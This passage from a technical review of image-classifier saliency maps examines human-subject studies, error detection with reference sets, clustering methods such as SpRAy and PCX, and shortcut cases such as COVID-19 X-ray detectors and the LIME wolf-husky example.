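- **ProtoTree**, which arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

Most of the studies used photographs of 200 bird species, and some used ImageNet. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants would rely on the explanation instead of their own knowledge.

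In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they accepted correct and wrong predictions. The last column gives the probability that an accepted prediction is correct, for a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Explanation | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Accepted predictions that are correct |
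|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 81% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 84% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 85% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 81% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 84% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 80% |

To see where the 81% in the first row comes from, take 1,000 predictions, of which 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. The viewer accepts 72.4% of the 800, or about 579, and 67.2% of the 200, or about 134. Of the 713 accepted predictions, 579 are correct:

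579 / 713 ≈ 0.81

The probability that a prediction was correct was already 80% before anyone looked at a map, so the viewer's approval raises it by about one percentage point. The viewer rejects 221 correct predictions and 66 wrong ones. Since 77% of the rejected predictions are correct, overruling the model whenever its map looks unconvincing would usually be a mistake.

Even the one-point gain is uncertain. Participants differed widely, with standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points, so a 5-point gap between the acceptance rates may be due to chance. The calculation also assumes that people would accept predictions at the same rates however accurate the model was.

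### Choosing among four maps

In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and chose the class they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird images, participants were right 71.2% of the time when the network's own prediction was correct, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. For BagNet, the figures were 45.6% and 32.0%. On ImageNet, the Grad-CAM figures were 51.2% and 30.0%.

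Comparing four maps therefore looks much more useful than judging one, as long as the network is right. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four classes the network had predicted, and the answers help to explain why. For the Grad-CAM bird maps, participants identified the predicted class 69.2% of the time when the prediction was correct, almost the same as the 71.2% rate for choosing the correct class. When the prediction was wrong, they still identified it 53.6% of the time. People often seem to see which class the network favours and then take that class to be the correct one. But anyone using the network already knows which class it favours from its prediction.

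For a model that is right 80% of the time, choosing from the maps would give the correct class in

0.8 × 71.2% + 0.2 × 26.4% ≈ 62%

of cases. Simply accepting the model's prediction would give 80%.

Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points for high-risk ones. After learning their scores, they lowered their ratings of how well they understood the method from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

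### Objections to HIVE

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that HIVE assumes every piece of an explanation is interpretable by itself. A prototype can point to an irrelevant patch of background, in which case it makes little sense to ask people how well it matches part of a new photograph. They also object that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides the strength of each match, although the network uses both together. Finally, they object that HIVE's rectangles can cover more of the image than the network responded to.

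These criticisms of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree give good reason to distrust the results for those two methods. They hardly affect the Grad-CAM results, since a Grad-CAM map is a single picture with no separate parts. But people also need some knowledge of birds to interpret a feature highlighted by Grad-CAM, so those results partly measure what the participants already knew. Kim and colleagues say that a better study would use bird experts and a real task.

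Hiding the class names also makes the test harder than ordinary use, where someone who sees the label "cardinal" can check whether the bird is red. But this check relies on the photograph and the label, and HIVE was designed to measure what the explanation contributes.

### Maps with labels and confidence scores

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, came closer to ordinary use. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the label from a ResNet-34 network and its confidence score, and said whether the label was correct. Half of them worked with ImageNet and half with 120 breeds of dog. Each participant had one of five kinds of help:

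- the confidence score only
- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the regions of a given size that give the highest class score
- a control map from another network, which finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that most resemble the photograph, according to the classifier's last convolutional layer

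The study dropped gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Before every question, all participants read a definition of the predicted class and saw three random training images of it, so nobody had to judge from a map alone.

For each dataset, the researchers chose 150 photographs that the network had classified correctly, 150 that it had misclassified and 150 that they had imperceptibly altered to fool it. These are the average accuracies:

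| Help | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Control map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, adding Grad-CAM to the confidence score barely helped people, and the three kinds of heatmap didn't differ significantly. People did significantly better with the nearest training images than with Grad-CAM or the control map. On dogs, they did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the nearest images than with the confidence score alone. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

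The nearest images helped when they showed a visible difference from the photograph. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the pictures of real lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked. A Grad-CAM map often just highlights the main object, whether the label is right or wrong. With dogs, the nearest images may show a breed that a layperson can't distinguish from the one in the photograph, which makes a wrong label more convincing.

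### Where the gain on natural images comes from

The strongest result in favour of maps appears when Nguyen and colleagues exclude the altered images and weight the rest to match ImageNet's natural mix of easy and hard images. In that analysis, an automatic rule that accepts a label when the network's confidence is at least 0.55 is right 80.8% of the time. People shown the confidence score are right 84.8% of the time, and people shown both the score and a Grad-CAM map are right 88.8% of the time.

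That gain of 4 percentage points could matter in practice, but the control map, which was made without the classifier, helped too. All three kinds of heatmap beat the automatic rule by about 6 to 8 points, so the control map gave at least half of the extra benefit that Grad-CAM gave. Some of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the object, which a map can do without explaining the network.

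The other complication is that Grad-CAM didn't help people find errors. In the unweighted set of natural images, half of the labels were correct, and Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy only from 73.2% to 73.9%. The table shows how often people accepted correct and wrong labels in that set. As before, the last column assumes a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Images and help | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Accepted labels that are correct |
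|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 90% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 90% |
| ImageNet, nearest images | 89.3% | 36.7% | 91% |
| Dogs, confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 84% |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 84% |
| Dogs, nearest images | 79.6% | 67.0% | 83% |

With Grad-CAM, people accepted more correct labels and also slightly more wrong ones, so a label they accepted was as likely to be correct as before. Most natural images are easy, and the network usually labels them correctly. For easy images with correct labels, Grad-CAM raised acceptance from 92.2% to 98.0%, which could account for nearly all of the 4-point gain. This higher acceptance helps people who wrongly reject many correct predictions, but it doesn't help them catch wrong ones.

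The same effect makes the nearest images look more useful on dogs than they were. In the natural mixture, people shown the nearest images had the best result, 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for the automatic rule, because they accepted 97.5% of the easy correct labels. But they caught only 33% of the wrong labels in the unweighted set, compared with 42% for people who had only the confidence score.

Nguyen and colleagues also cite experiments outside image classification in which attribution maps helped people sort texts by book category, judge the sentiment of film reviews, detect fake reviews and predict low blood oxygen during surgery. However, the maps made little difference to estimates of house prices and sometimes made them worse. Where the maps helped, they may have highlighted a word or measurement that the reader had overlooked, whereas the main object in a photograph is hard to miss.

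Part of the success with text also comes from people accepting more of the model's predictions. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations improved the joint accuracy of people and models by making people more willing to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study of deceptive reviews in which highlighted words increased people's trust in the model's predictions even when the researchers chose the words at random.

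### Automatic metrics and human success

If automatic metrics predicted how much a map helps people, researchers could do without most of these studies. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three metrics that check a map against a box drawn around the object:

- **Pointing game:** whether the brightest point lies inside the box.
- **Intersection over union (IoU):** the area that the thresholded map and the box share, divided by the area that they cover together.
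- **Localization:** whether a box drawn around the thresholded map has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box.

The correlations with human accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets. People often judged a label correctly when the map hardly overlapped with the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves. Kim and colleagues similarly found almost no relation between such metrics and participants' confidence in the predictions.

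These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Only about two people in each group judged any one image, so accuracy on a single image is very noisy, and noise lowers correlations. The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues covers only images that the network classified correctly, because the boxes mark the true class, so it can't show whether the metrics predict how well people catch errors. All of these metrics measure overlap with an object, not faithfulness, so the results don't show how well deletion or other removal scores would predict human success.

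The relationship between overlap and human success probably also depends on the task. Both improved in the study by Bilgiç and colleagues, whose correction raised the average IoU of Grad-CAM maps for CLIP from 44.7% to 51.4% on one set of images and helped people name the class behind a map on another. This is expected, since to tell which object a map highlights, people need it to cover that object and leave out the other. Deciding whether a label is correct often requires a detail of the object, and a map that covers the whole object doesn't show which detail matters.

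### Experts and newer models

Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used the nearest training images were right 76.7% of the time. So knowing how Grad-CAM works didn't give the experts an advantage over the lay participants, who had scored 72.6% with it. But the groups were too small to establish the size of any difference, and no experts were tested with only the confidence score. Their expertise was also in networks rather than in the animals and objects in the photographs.

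In 2026, Bhusal and colleagues extended this work to people who know computer vision, though with small convolutional networks, while Bilgiç and colleagues tested more recent kinds of model with the general public. Neither group asked participants whether a prediction was correct, so the studies can't show whether people would judge the predictions of newer models any better than those of a ResNet-34.

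## Comparing a map with a reference set

Most people in these studies had to judge maps without knowing what the network's maps usually look like when it is right and when it is wrong. A reference set of maps from labelled examples lets people compare a map with both kinds, because the labels give the correct answers, which a single map does not include.

### Building a reference set

Building a reference set takes five steps:

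1. **Choose the examples.** They need known labels and should come from the same source as the new cases. Training images are a poor choice because the network has often memorized their labels and makes few errors on them.
2. **Make all the maps in the same way**, with the same method, layer and baseline input. Each map should explain the class the network predicted, since nobody knows the true class of a new case.
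3. **Keep the original scores** instead of rescaling each map for display.
4. **Summarize each map by something measurable**, such as the share of attribution on the background. It is best to choose this property in advance, because someone who tries twenty properties will probably find one that differs by chance.
5. **See where the new map falls** among the correct and the wrong reference cases.

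Suppose a network is wrong 10% of the time, and a new map puts 40% of its attribution on the background. In the reference set, 30% of the correct cases and 60% of the wrong ones have at least that much on the background. Out of 1,000 predictions, that makes 270 of the 900 correct ones and 60 of the 100 wrong ones. The chance that the new prediction is wrong is therefore

60 / (60 + 270) ≈ 18%

With other reference rates, the same map would lead to a different conclusion:

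| Correct cases with at least 40% on the background | Wrong cases with at least 40% on the background | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 18% |
| 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% | 5% |

The last row could describe a bird classifier that does best when it can see the bird's habitat. Without the reference rates, nobody can tell whether 40% is a good sign, a bad sign or neither. Even in the first row, 82% of such predictions are correct, so the map might justify checking the prediction but not overruling the network.

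The 18% may also contain nothing new, because the network already gives a confidence score with each prediction. Suppose the 1,000 cases divide as follows:

| Confidence | Background share | Correct | Wrong | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | At least 40% | 144 | 4 | 2.7% |
| High | Below 40% | 576 | 16 | 2.7% |
| Low | At least 40% | 126 | 56 | 31% |
| Low | Below 40% | 54 | 24 | 31% |

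As before, 270 correct and 60 wrong cases in total have at least 40% of their attribution on the background. But the map doesn't help predict errors once the confidence is known. High background attribution is associated with errors here only because both are more common when confidence is low. A test of maps as error detectors therefore has to check whether they improve on the confidence score alone.

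### Choosing what to compare with

| Reference | What the comparison can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Other classes for the same input | Which features favour this class over the others | Whether the predicted class is correct |
| Correct examples of the same class | Whether the network is treating this input as it usually does | Whether an unusual case is also a wrong one |
| Known errors | Whether the case resembles earlier mistakes | Whether it is a new kind of mistake |
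| A group chosen by the user | How the input differs from that group | Whether the difference affected the prediction |

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that a map is ambiguous unless its user knows what it is relative to. They classify maps as pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern a single class or a group of classes ("Why dog?"). Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the network classified the image as a dog rather than a cat.

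Elisha and colleagues also point out that the usual removal tests only suit pointwise maps. Suppose removing a region lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.6 to 0.4 and that of "shih-tzu" from 0.3 to 0.1. A deletion test would count the region as important, but the gap between the classes is still 0.3, so the region doesn't explain why one beat the other. For contrastive maps, they therefore measure how removing a region changes the gap.

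Known errors are useful for repairing a network. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin and Borgnia (2021) scored a network's parameters instead of an image's pixels, to find the parameters responsible for a mistake. Adjusting a few of the highest-scoring parameters to correct the classification of one image also corrected it for other images with similar parameter scores. This is good evidence that the scores had grouped mistakes with a common cause. The method needs images already known to be misclassified, so it does not detect errors.

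### Several classes, one image

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, build the comparison between classes into the map. Their method, VAR, first makes a map for each class in a chosen set. At every pixel, it then compares the rescaled scores H with a softmax:

M_c = e^(H_c/0.1) / Σₖ e^(Hₖ/0.1)

With n classes, an even split would give each class 1/n. VAR gives a pixel the score H_c · M_c for class c if M_c exceeds 1/n by more than 0.01, and zero otherwise.

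The choice of classes can decide what the map shows. Suppose a patch of fur scores 0.8 for "husky" and 0.8 for "wolf". If these are the only two classes, M is 0.5 for both, which is no more than an even split, so the fur disappears from both maps. If the user adds "banana", for which the fur scores 0.1, M is still almost 0.5 for the two animals, but an even split is now 0.33. The fur reappears in both maps with a score of 0.4, although the image and the network are the same.

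Walter and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the classes: a set that suits the task, the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or just the most and least probable. The first might help a doctor deciding between two diseases.

In tests with a ResNet-50 network on grids of four photographs, VAR raised the share of attribution in the correct photograph from 0.35 to 0.89 for guided backpropagation and from 0.42 to 0.58 for Integrated Gradients. But VAR compared exactly the four classes in the grid, so it relied on information about which other objects were in the picture. On ordinary photographs with several objects, guided backpropagation's share on the correct object rose only from 0.15 to 0.22.

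Guided backpropagation improves even though its maps for different classes can look nearly identical, so small differences between those maps evidently contain information that a viewer can't see. But a VAR map, like any other map, can't show by itself whether the network is right.

### An image and a group of other images

In *DiffCAM* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues compare an image with a group of reference images. Their motivating example is a student who fails a language test that depends mostly on writing. The student reads poorly but writes as well as the average student who passed. A gradient would emphasize writing, because the result is most sensitive to it, whereas a comparison with the students who passed would highlight the poor reading.

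Like Grad-CAM, DiffCAM adds up the grids Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer, but it chooses the weights differently:

w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

map = Σₖ wₖAᵏ

Here z lists the average activity of each grid for the image, μ is the mean of these lists over the reference group, and S measures how much the lists vary within the group. Suppose the image differs from the group's mean by 2 in each of two uncorrelated grids, and S is 1 for the first grid and 4 for the second. The weights are then 2 and 0.5. The first grid counts four times as much because the reference images vary less there.

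The user can choose all other classes, a single class, or even the image's own class as the reference group. Li and colleagues used the last option for handwritten zeros that a network had misread, mostly as sixes. With the training set's zeros as the reference group, the maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray curves or dots.

These are plausible reasons for the errors, but DiffCAM doesn't use the prediction when it makes a map. It would highlight the same stroke even if the network's final layer gave that stroke no weight. Li and colleagues say only that one can "reasonably suspect" these features. Closing the gap in the loop and running the network again would test whether the stroke caused the error. In removal tests on ImageNet, DiffCAM's maps did about as well as those of similar methods, so the differences it finds often matter to the output.

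### Whether right and wrong predictions have different maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, made a direct comparison. They trained ResNet-18 networks on data with a misleading cue and reversed the cue in the test data:

- In **synthetic images**, the network had to tell one cross from two. A small box in one of the bottom corners gave away the answer during training.
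- In **X-rays of enlarged hearts**, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two imaging centres.
- In **X-rays of pneumonia**, 90% of the sick patients in the training set had been X-rayed from the same direction, either front or back.

They then averaged the Integrated Gradients maps separately for correct and wrong predictions. The two averages were obviously different on the synthetic images but not on the X-rays, even for networks trained without the misleading cue.

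A difference is easy to find in the synthetic task because a network that relies on the box gets every test image wrong, so errors coincide with attribution to the box. A network that analyzes X-rays probably combines many cues and can make a mistake while using the same regions as usual.

But comparing averages by eye is a crude test. Viviano and colleagues dropped the signs of the scores, smoothed the maps and showed only the upper half of the values. If errors involve the left shoulder in some patients and the abdomen in others, the average may look ordinary. Their result makes a large difference in the same place in every image unlikely, but a measured property of single maps might still separate the two groups.

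They also tried to improve the networks by training them to ignore everything outside a region that should contain the relevant anatomy. ActDiff penalizes a network if shuffling the pixels outside the region changes its internal activity, and GradMask penalizes gradients outside the region. The table gives the results on X-rays with the misleading cue. AUC is the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

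| Task and training | AUC | Overlap of maps with the region |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Heart, ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Heart, GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Pneumonia, ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pneumonia, ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Pneumonia, GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 |

ActDiff made the maps look much better on the heart task but hardly improved the network. On the pneumonia task, it greatly improved the network, although the overlap fell. Choosing the pneumonia network with the most sensible maps would have meant choosing GradMask, which did no better than guessing.

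The overlap measures plausibility, so the maps may still have been faithful. Viviano and colleagues suggest that misleading cues could also lie inside the region, where this measure can't detect them. They caution that their samples were small and that their training and test data differed greatly.

Studies with human participants offer some indirect support. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) describes three studies in which maps didn't help people deal with wrong predictions, presumably because the maps "looked almost identical for correct and incorrect predictions". The review offers this as an explanation but didn't measure it.

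### Flagging errors from stored heatmaps

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) builds an automatic detector from a reference set. Its "semantic heatmaps" are grids that compare 18 concepts in pairs. They don't score pixels, so they are not attribution maps. The cell for "metallic > ears" is 1 if the network's internal description of the image is closer to "metallic" than to "ears", and 0 otherwise. The paper makes this comparison by translating that description into the feature space of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

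For each predicted class, Hu and colleagues stored one summary heatmap of correct cases and one of errors. Their detector flags a new image if its heatmap overlaps more with the summary of errors than with the summary of correct cases. They used three quarters of the test images to build the summaries and the rest to test the detector.

The network, a ResNet-18, was very accurate. It misclassified only 163 of 5,000 images, so never raising an alarm would be right 96.7% of the time. According to the totals in the results table, the detector caught 16.3% of the errors and correctly passed 95.1% of the correct predictions. In the held-out quarter, this means roughly:

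| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| About 41 wrong predictions | 7 | 34 |
| About 1,209 correct predictions | 59 | 1,150 |

The detector was therefore right about 92.5% of the time, which is worse than never raising an alarm. That comparison is a little unfair, because a missed error may do far more harm than a false alarm. The chance of an error was higher when the detector raised an alarm, at 10% compared with about 3%, but the detector missed 34 of the 41 errors.

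The results for single classes look much better, with between 50% and 100% of errors caught, and the introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80%. The total of 16.3% can't be an average of these figures, and Hu and colleagues don't explain where it comes from. With 41 errors over ten classes, each class has only about four, so "50%" may mean two out of four. Some classes also had many false alarms. For horses, the detector passed only 7.7% of correct predictions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they had few errors to build the summaries from.

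Their table doesn't compare the detector with the network's confidence score. Other figures in the paper suggest that a stronger alternative would be to run CLIP on the same image and flag it if the two predictions differ. CLIP correctly classified 145 of the 163 images that the network got wrong, so this check would have caught at least 89% of the errors. CLIP's overall accuracy was 98.79%, which implies only about 42 false alarms in the test set. Hu and colleagues rejected CLIP as a detector because it needs too much computation, which is a reasonable concern for a small device but less so for a hospital.

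### Improving on confidence

The usual confidence score is the highest softmax probability. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that this score consistently predicts errors better than detectors based on internal features, most of which were designed to spot unfamiliar images. Much of what those detectors measure is redundant because the network's final layer has already used it. The paper also calculates that in one vision transformer, small changes in 767 of the 768 directions of feature space have no immediate effect on the confidence score, so a good detector could in principle use the information in those directions. The paper's own method adds most to confidence in networks whose confidence score predicts errors poorly.

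The same redundancy may limit attribution maps, which come from the same network, but it isn't inevitable. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, rank concepts by how strongly an image activates them and use the ranking to detect errors. They report cutting the false positive rate by 3.7% on ImageNet and 9% on the satellite images of EuroSAT. Their method uses concepts, so its success doesn't show that a pixel map would do as well.

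*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) sets out a suitable test for pixel maps. It summarizes Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP maps by how concentrated the attribution is in the chest, adjusted for the size of the area. Its three hypotheses, fixed in advance, are that maps become less concentrated at a new hospital, that false alarms have less concentrated maps than correct detections, and that adding this measure to the confidence score improves error detection. The second could be true without the third, as in the example with high and low confidence. According to the paper, no earlier study had tested whether explanations detect individual errors better than confidence does after a real change of hospital.

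*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) extends the idea to language models. It builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, with links that represent how words and internal features influence one another. A classifier then predicts from the shape of the graph whether the step is correct. The classifier needs steps already marked as correct or incorrect, so this method also depends on a reference set.

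### Averaging and clustering maps

Rao and colleagues average a method's maps to judge it as a whole. They sort the maps by localization score, divide them into groups ranging from the best 2% and the next 3% down to the worst 2%, and average the maps in each group. Most methods behaved consistently over a wide range of images but differed at the extremes. A striking map in a publication could come from either extreme, and readers can compare it with the averages to see how typical it is.

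This works because the correct photograph is always in the same cell of the grid. In ordinary photographs, a watermark that appears in different corners would fade in the average.

Clustering avoids this problem by grouping similar maps before anyone looks at them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, call their method Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy:

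1. Make an LRP map of every image for the class in question.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group them by similarity with spectral clustering, which finds clusters in a network of links between similar maps.
4. Look for large gaps in the eigenvalues that the clustering produces, since these indicate clearly separate groups.
5. Have a person inspect the groups.

SpRAy sorted a classifier's maps for horse photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 images, into four groups. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older type of model that is not a neural network. Maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings. The other two groups highlighted a source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag.

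The researchers then tested the suspicion by editing the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the predictions of a neural network trained on the same collection.

Single maps had already pointed to the tag, so this case doesn't prove that clustering is necessary. The neural network's maps for "aeroplane" are better evidence. SpRAy found a group of them that highlighted the image borders, where software had added padding to make the photographs square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, but Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the pattern when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

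SpRAy can be used without knowing which predictions were correct. It can show that a network treats some images differently, but a person still has to decide whether the difference is a fault. It also needs enough examples of each kind. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to group images when very few lacked the misleading cue, and found that it performed poorly with such imbalance and with complex features. A watermark is an easy case because it is small, bright and nearly always the same.

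### Comparing a prediction with prototypes

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, compare each new prediction with the network's usual reasoning for that class. Instead of pixels, their method, PCX, scores the units in one of the network's later layers and treats each unit as a concept, such as "feather" or "water". Every image gets a list ν of these scores. PCX then describes the lists for a class's training images as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters:

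p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Each cluster has a centre μᵢ, which is its prototype, a spread Σᵢ and a share λᵢ of the images. A low p(ν) means the prediction is unusual for its class, and the difference ν − μᵢ shows which concepts the network used more or less than normal. For one flamingo image, the network used "water" more than normal and "red colour" less.

Dreyer and colleagues tested how well PCX could detect pictures of rooms, landscapes, textures and other things when the networks had been trained on 200 species of birds. Averaged over three networks, PCX reached an AUC of 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for the confidence score. On networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a method called Energy did slightly better than PCX.

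So PCX beats confidence in one setting, where the task is to detect unfamiliar pictures rather than errors. These tasks differ because the network may correctly label an outlier, such as a flamingo in unusually deep water, and may misclassify a dog that looks perfectly typical of the wrong breed. The octopus that VGG-16 called an eel could be an outlier or could look typical of the eel class, and only a comparison with prototypes for "eel" would show which.

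What counts as usual also depends on settings such as the number of prototypes. For the class "carton", researchers using PCX found an unusual group of images of cats in boxes, where the network used the cats as evidence for a carton. When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, the cats got their own prototype. A new picture of a cat in a box would then count as usual, even though the network's reasoning had not improved.

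### When a reference set misleads

A reference set can go out of date when the data changes. In the background example, suppose another hospital's X-rays have wider margins, and 60% of correct cases there have at least 40% of the attribution on the background, the same share as wrong cases. A prediction with such a map then has a 10% chance of being wrong, but staff who use the old reference rates would still calculate 18%. They would also recheck twice as many correct predictions as expected. New labelled cases from that hospital would reveal the problem, but they take time to collect, and a detector is most useful before they are available.

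A good model also makes few errors from which to estimate these rates. If the 60% in the example came from 12 out of 20 wrong cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 36% to 81%. The chance of error could then be anywhere from 12% to 23%, even if the rate for correct cases is exact. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, finding 20 errors takes about 1,000 labelled cases, and those errors may include several unrelated kinds of mistake. PCX has a similar problem because its estimates of the clusters' spread become unstable with few images.

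A flaw is hardest to notice when all or most of the reference cases share it. Dreyer and colleagues found that the most characteristic concept in the main prototype for "carton" was a Chinese watermark over the whole picture. A new image with the watermark would match the prototype well and pass as normal. Similarly, a horse photograph with a source tag would resemble many correct reference cases, because the tag predicts the right label throughout that collection. Delzer and Bender point out that validation and test data often contain the same misleading cues as the training data, so high accuracy on them doesn't rule out this problem. The labels can also be wrong. Dreyer and colleagues found prototypes of tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car".

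If the reference examples share a flaw, adding more from the same source won't reveal it. Examples from elsewhere may, and so may changing the images, as with the tag on the Ferrari. Inspecting the prototypes also helps, if a person can recognize the flaw. Dreyer and colleagues found one this way when a blurred picture of a room passed as a normal "Windsor tie". The network had learned to associate blur with ties because many of its training pictures of ties were low-resolution.

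Some differences don't appear in pixel maps, whatever the reference set. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) studied one classifier for big noses and another for pointy noses. Both heatmaps highlight the nose, so comparing them can't distinguish the classifiers. Cohen and colleagues instead altered a face until the "pointy nose" score fell, then gave the altered picture to the other classifier, whose "big nose" score rose. Removing the evidence for a pointy nose also lowered the score for rosy cheeks, a link they consider probably spurious.

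## Cases from practice, medicine included

People have sometimes found a serious fault in a model after looking at a few maps without a reference set. Such cases are the best evidence for reading maps one at a time, but the maps were rarely the only evidence of the fault.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained DenseNet-121 networks in the same way. The COVID-19-positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly.

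The maps came from Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. One map was brightest at the bottom corners of the X-ray, and another highlighted only the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to test how much these features mattered. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and in another negative X-ray they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive X-rays. As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The last column is derived from their p-values.

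| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about a million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

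These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps, although the table covers only three images.

The researchers could have found the fault without maps. They already knew something was wrong because the networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Averaging all the images from each source reveals the different markers and borders. The researchers also exposed these differences by training a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive, since it changed the markers and borders as well as the lungs.

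But the test at other hospitals didn't show what the networks were using, and it can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. For example, patient positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets that DeGrave and colleagues used.

In lecture notes from April 2026, also called *Saliency Maps*, Kris Sankaran teaches this case with a single map that highlights a hospital's tag. Using one map makes the discovery look easier than it was, because a map that highlights both the lungs and a marker could also come from a network that relies mostly on the lungs.

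*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) shows how ambiguous maps can be. Maps of correct predictions highlighted the lower lungs, but some also highlighted tubes, wires and annotations. The paper describes this extra highlighting only as "possibly" a sign of shortcuts. Editing the tubes, wires and annotations out of the images and rerunning the network would help show whether it relies on them.

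### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known example of a map exposing a bad model comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a simple classifier on a flawed set of 20 photographs, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

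Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students then saw the same ten photographs with LIME maps.

| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
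| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

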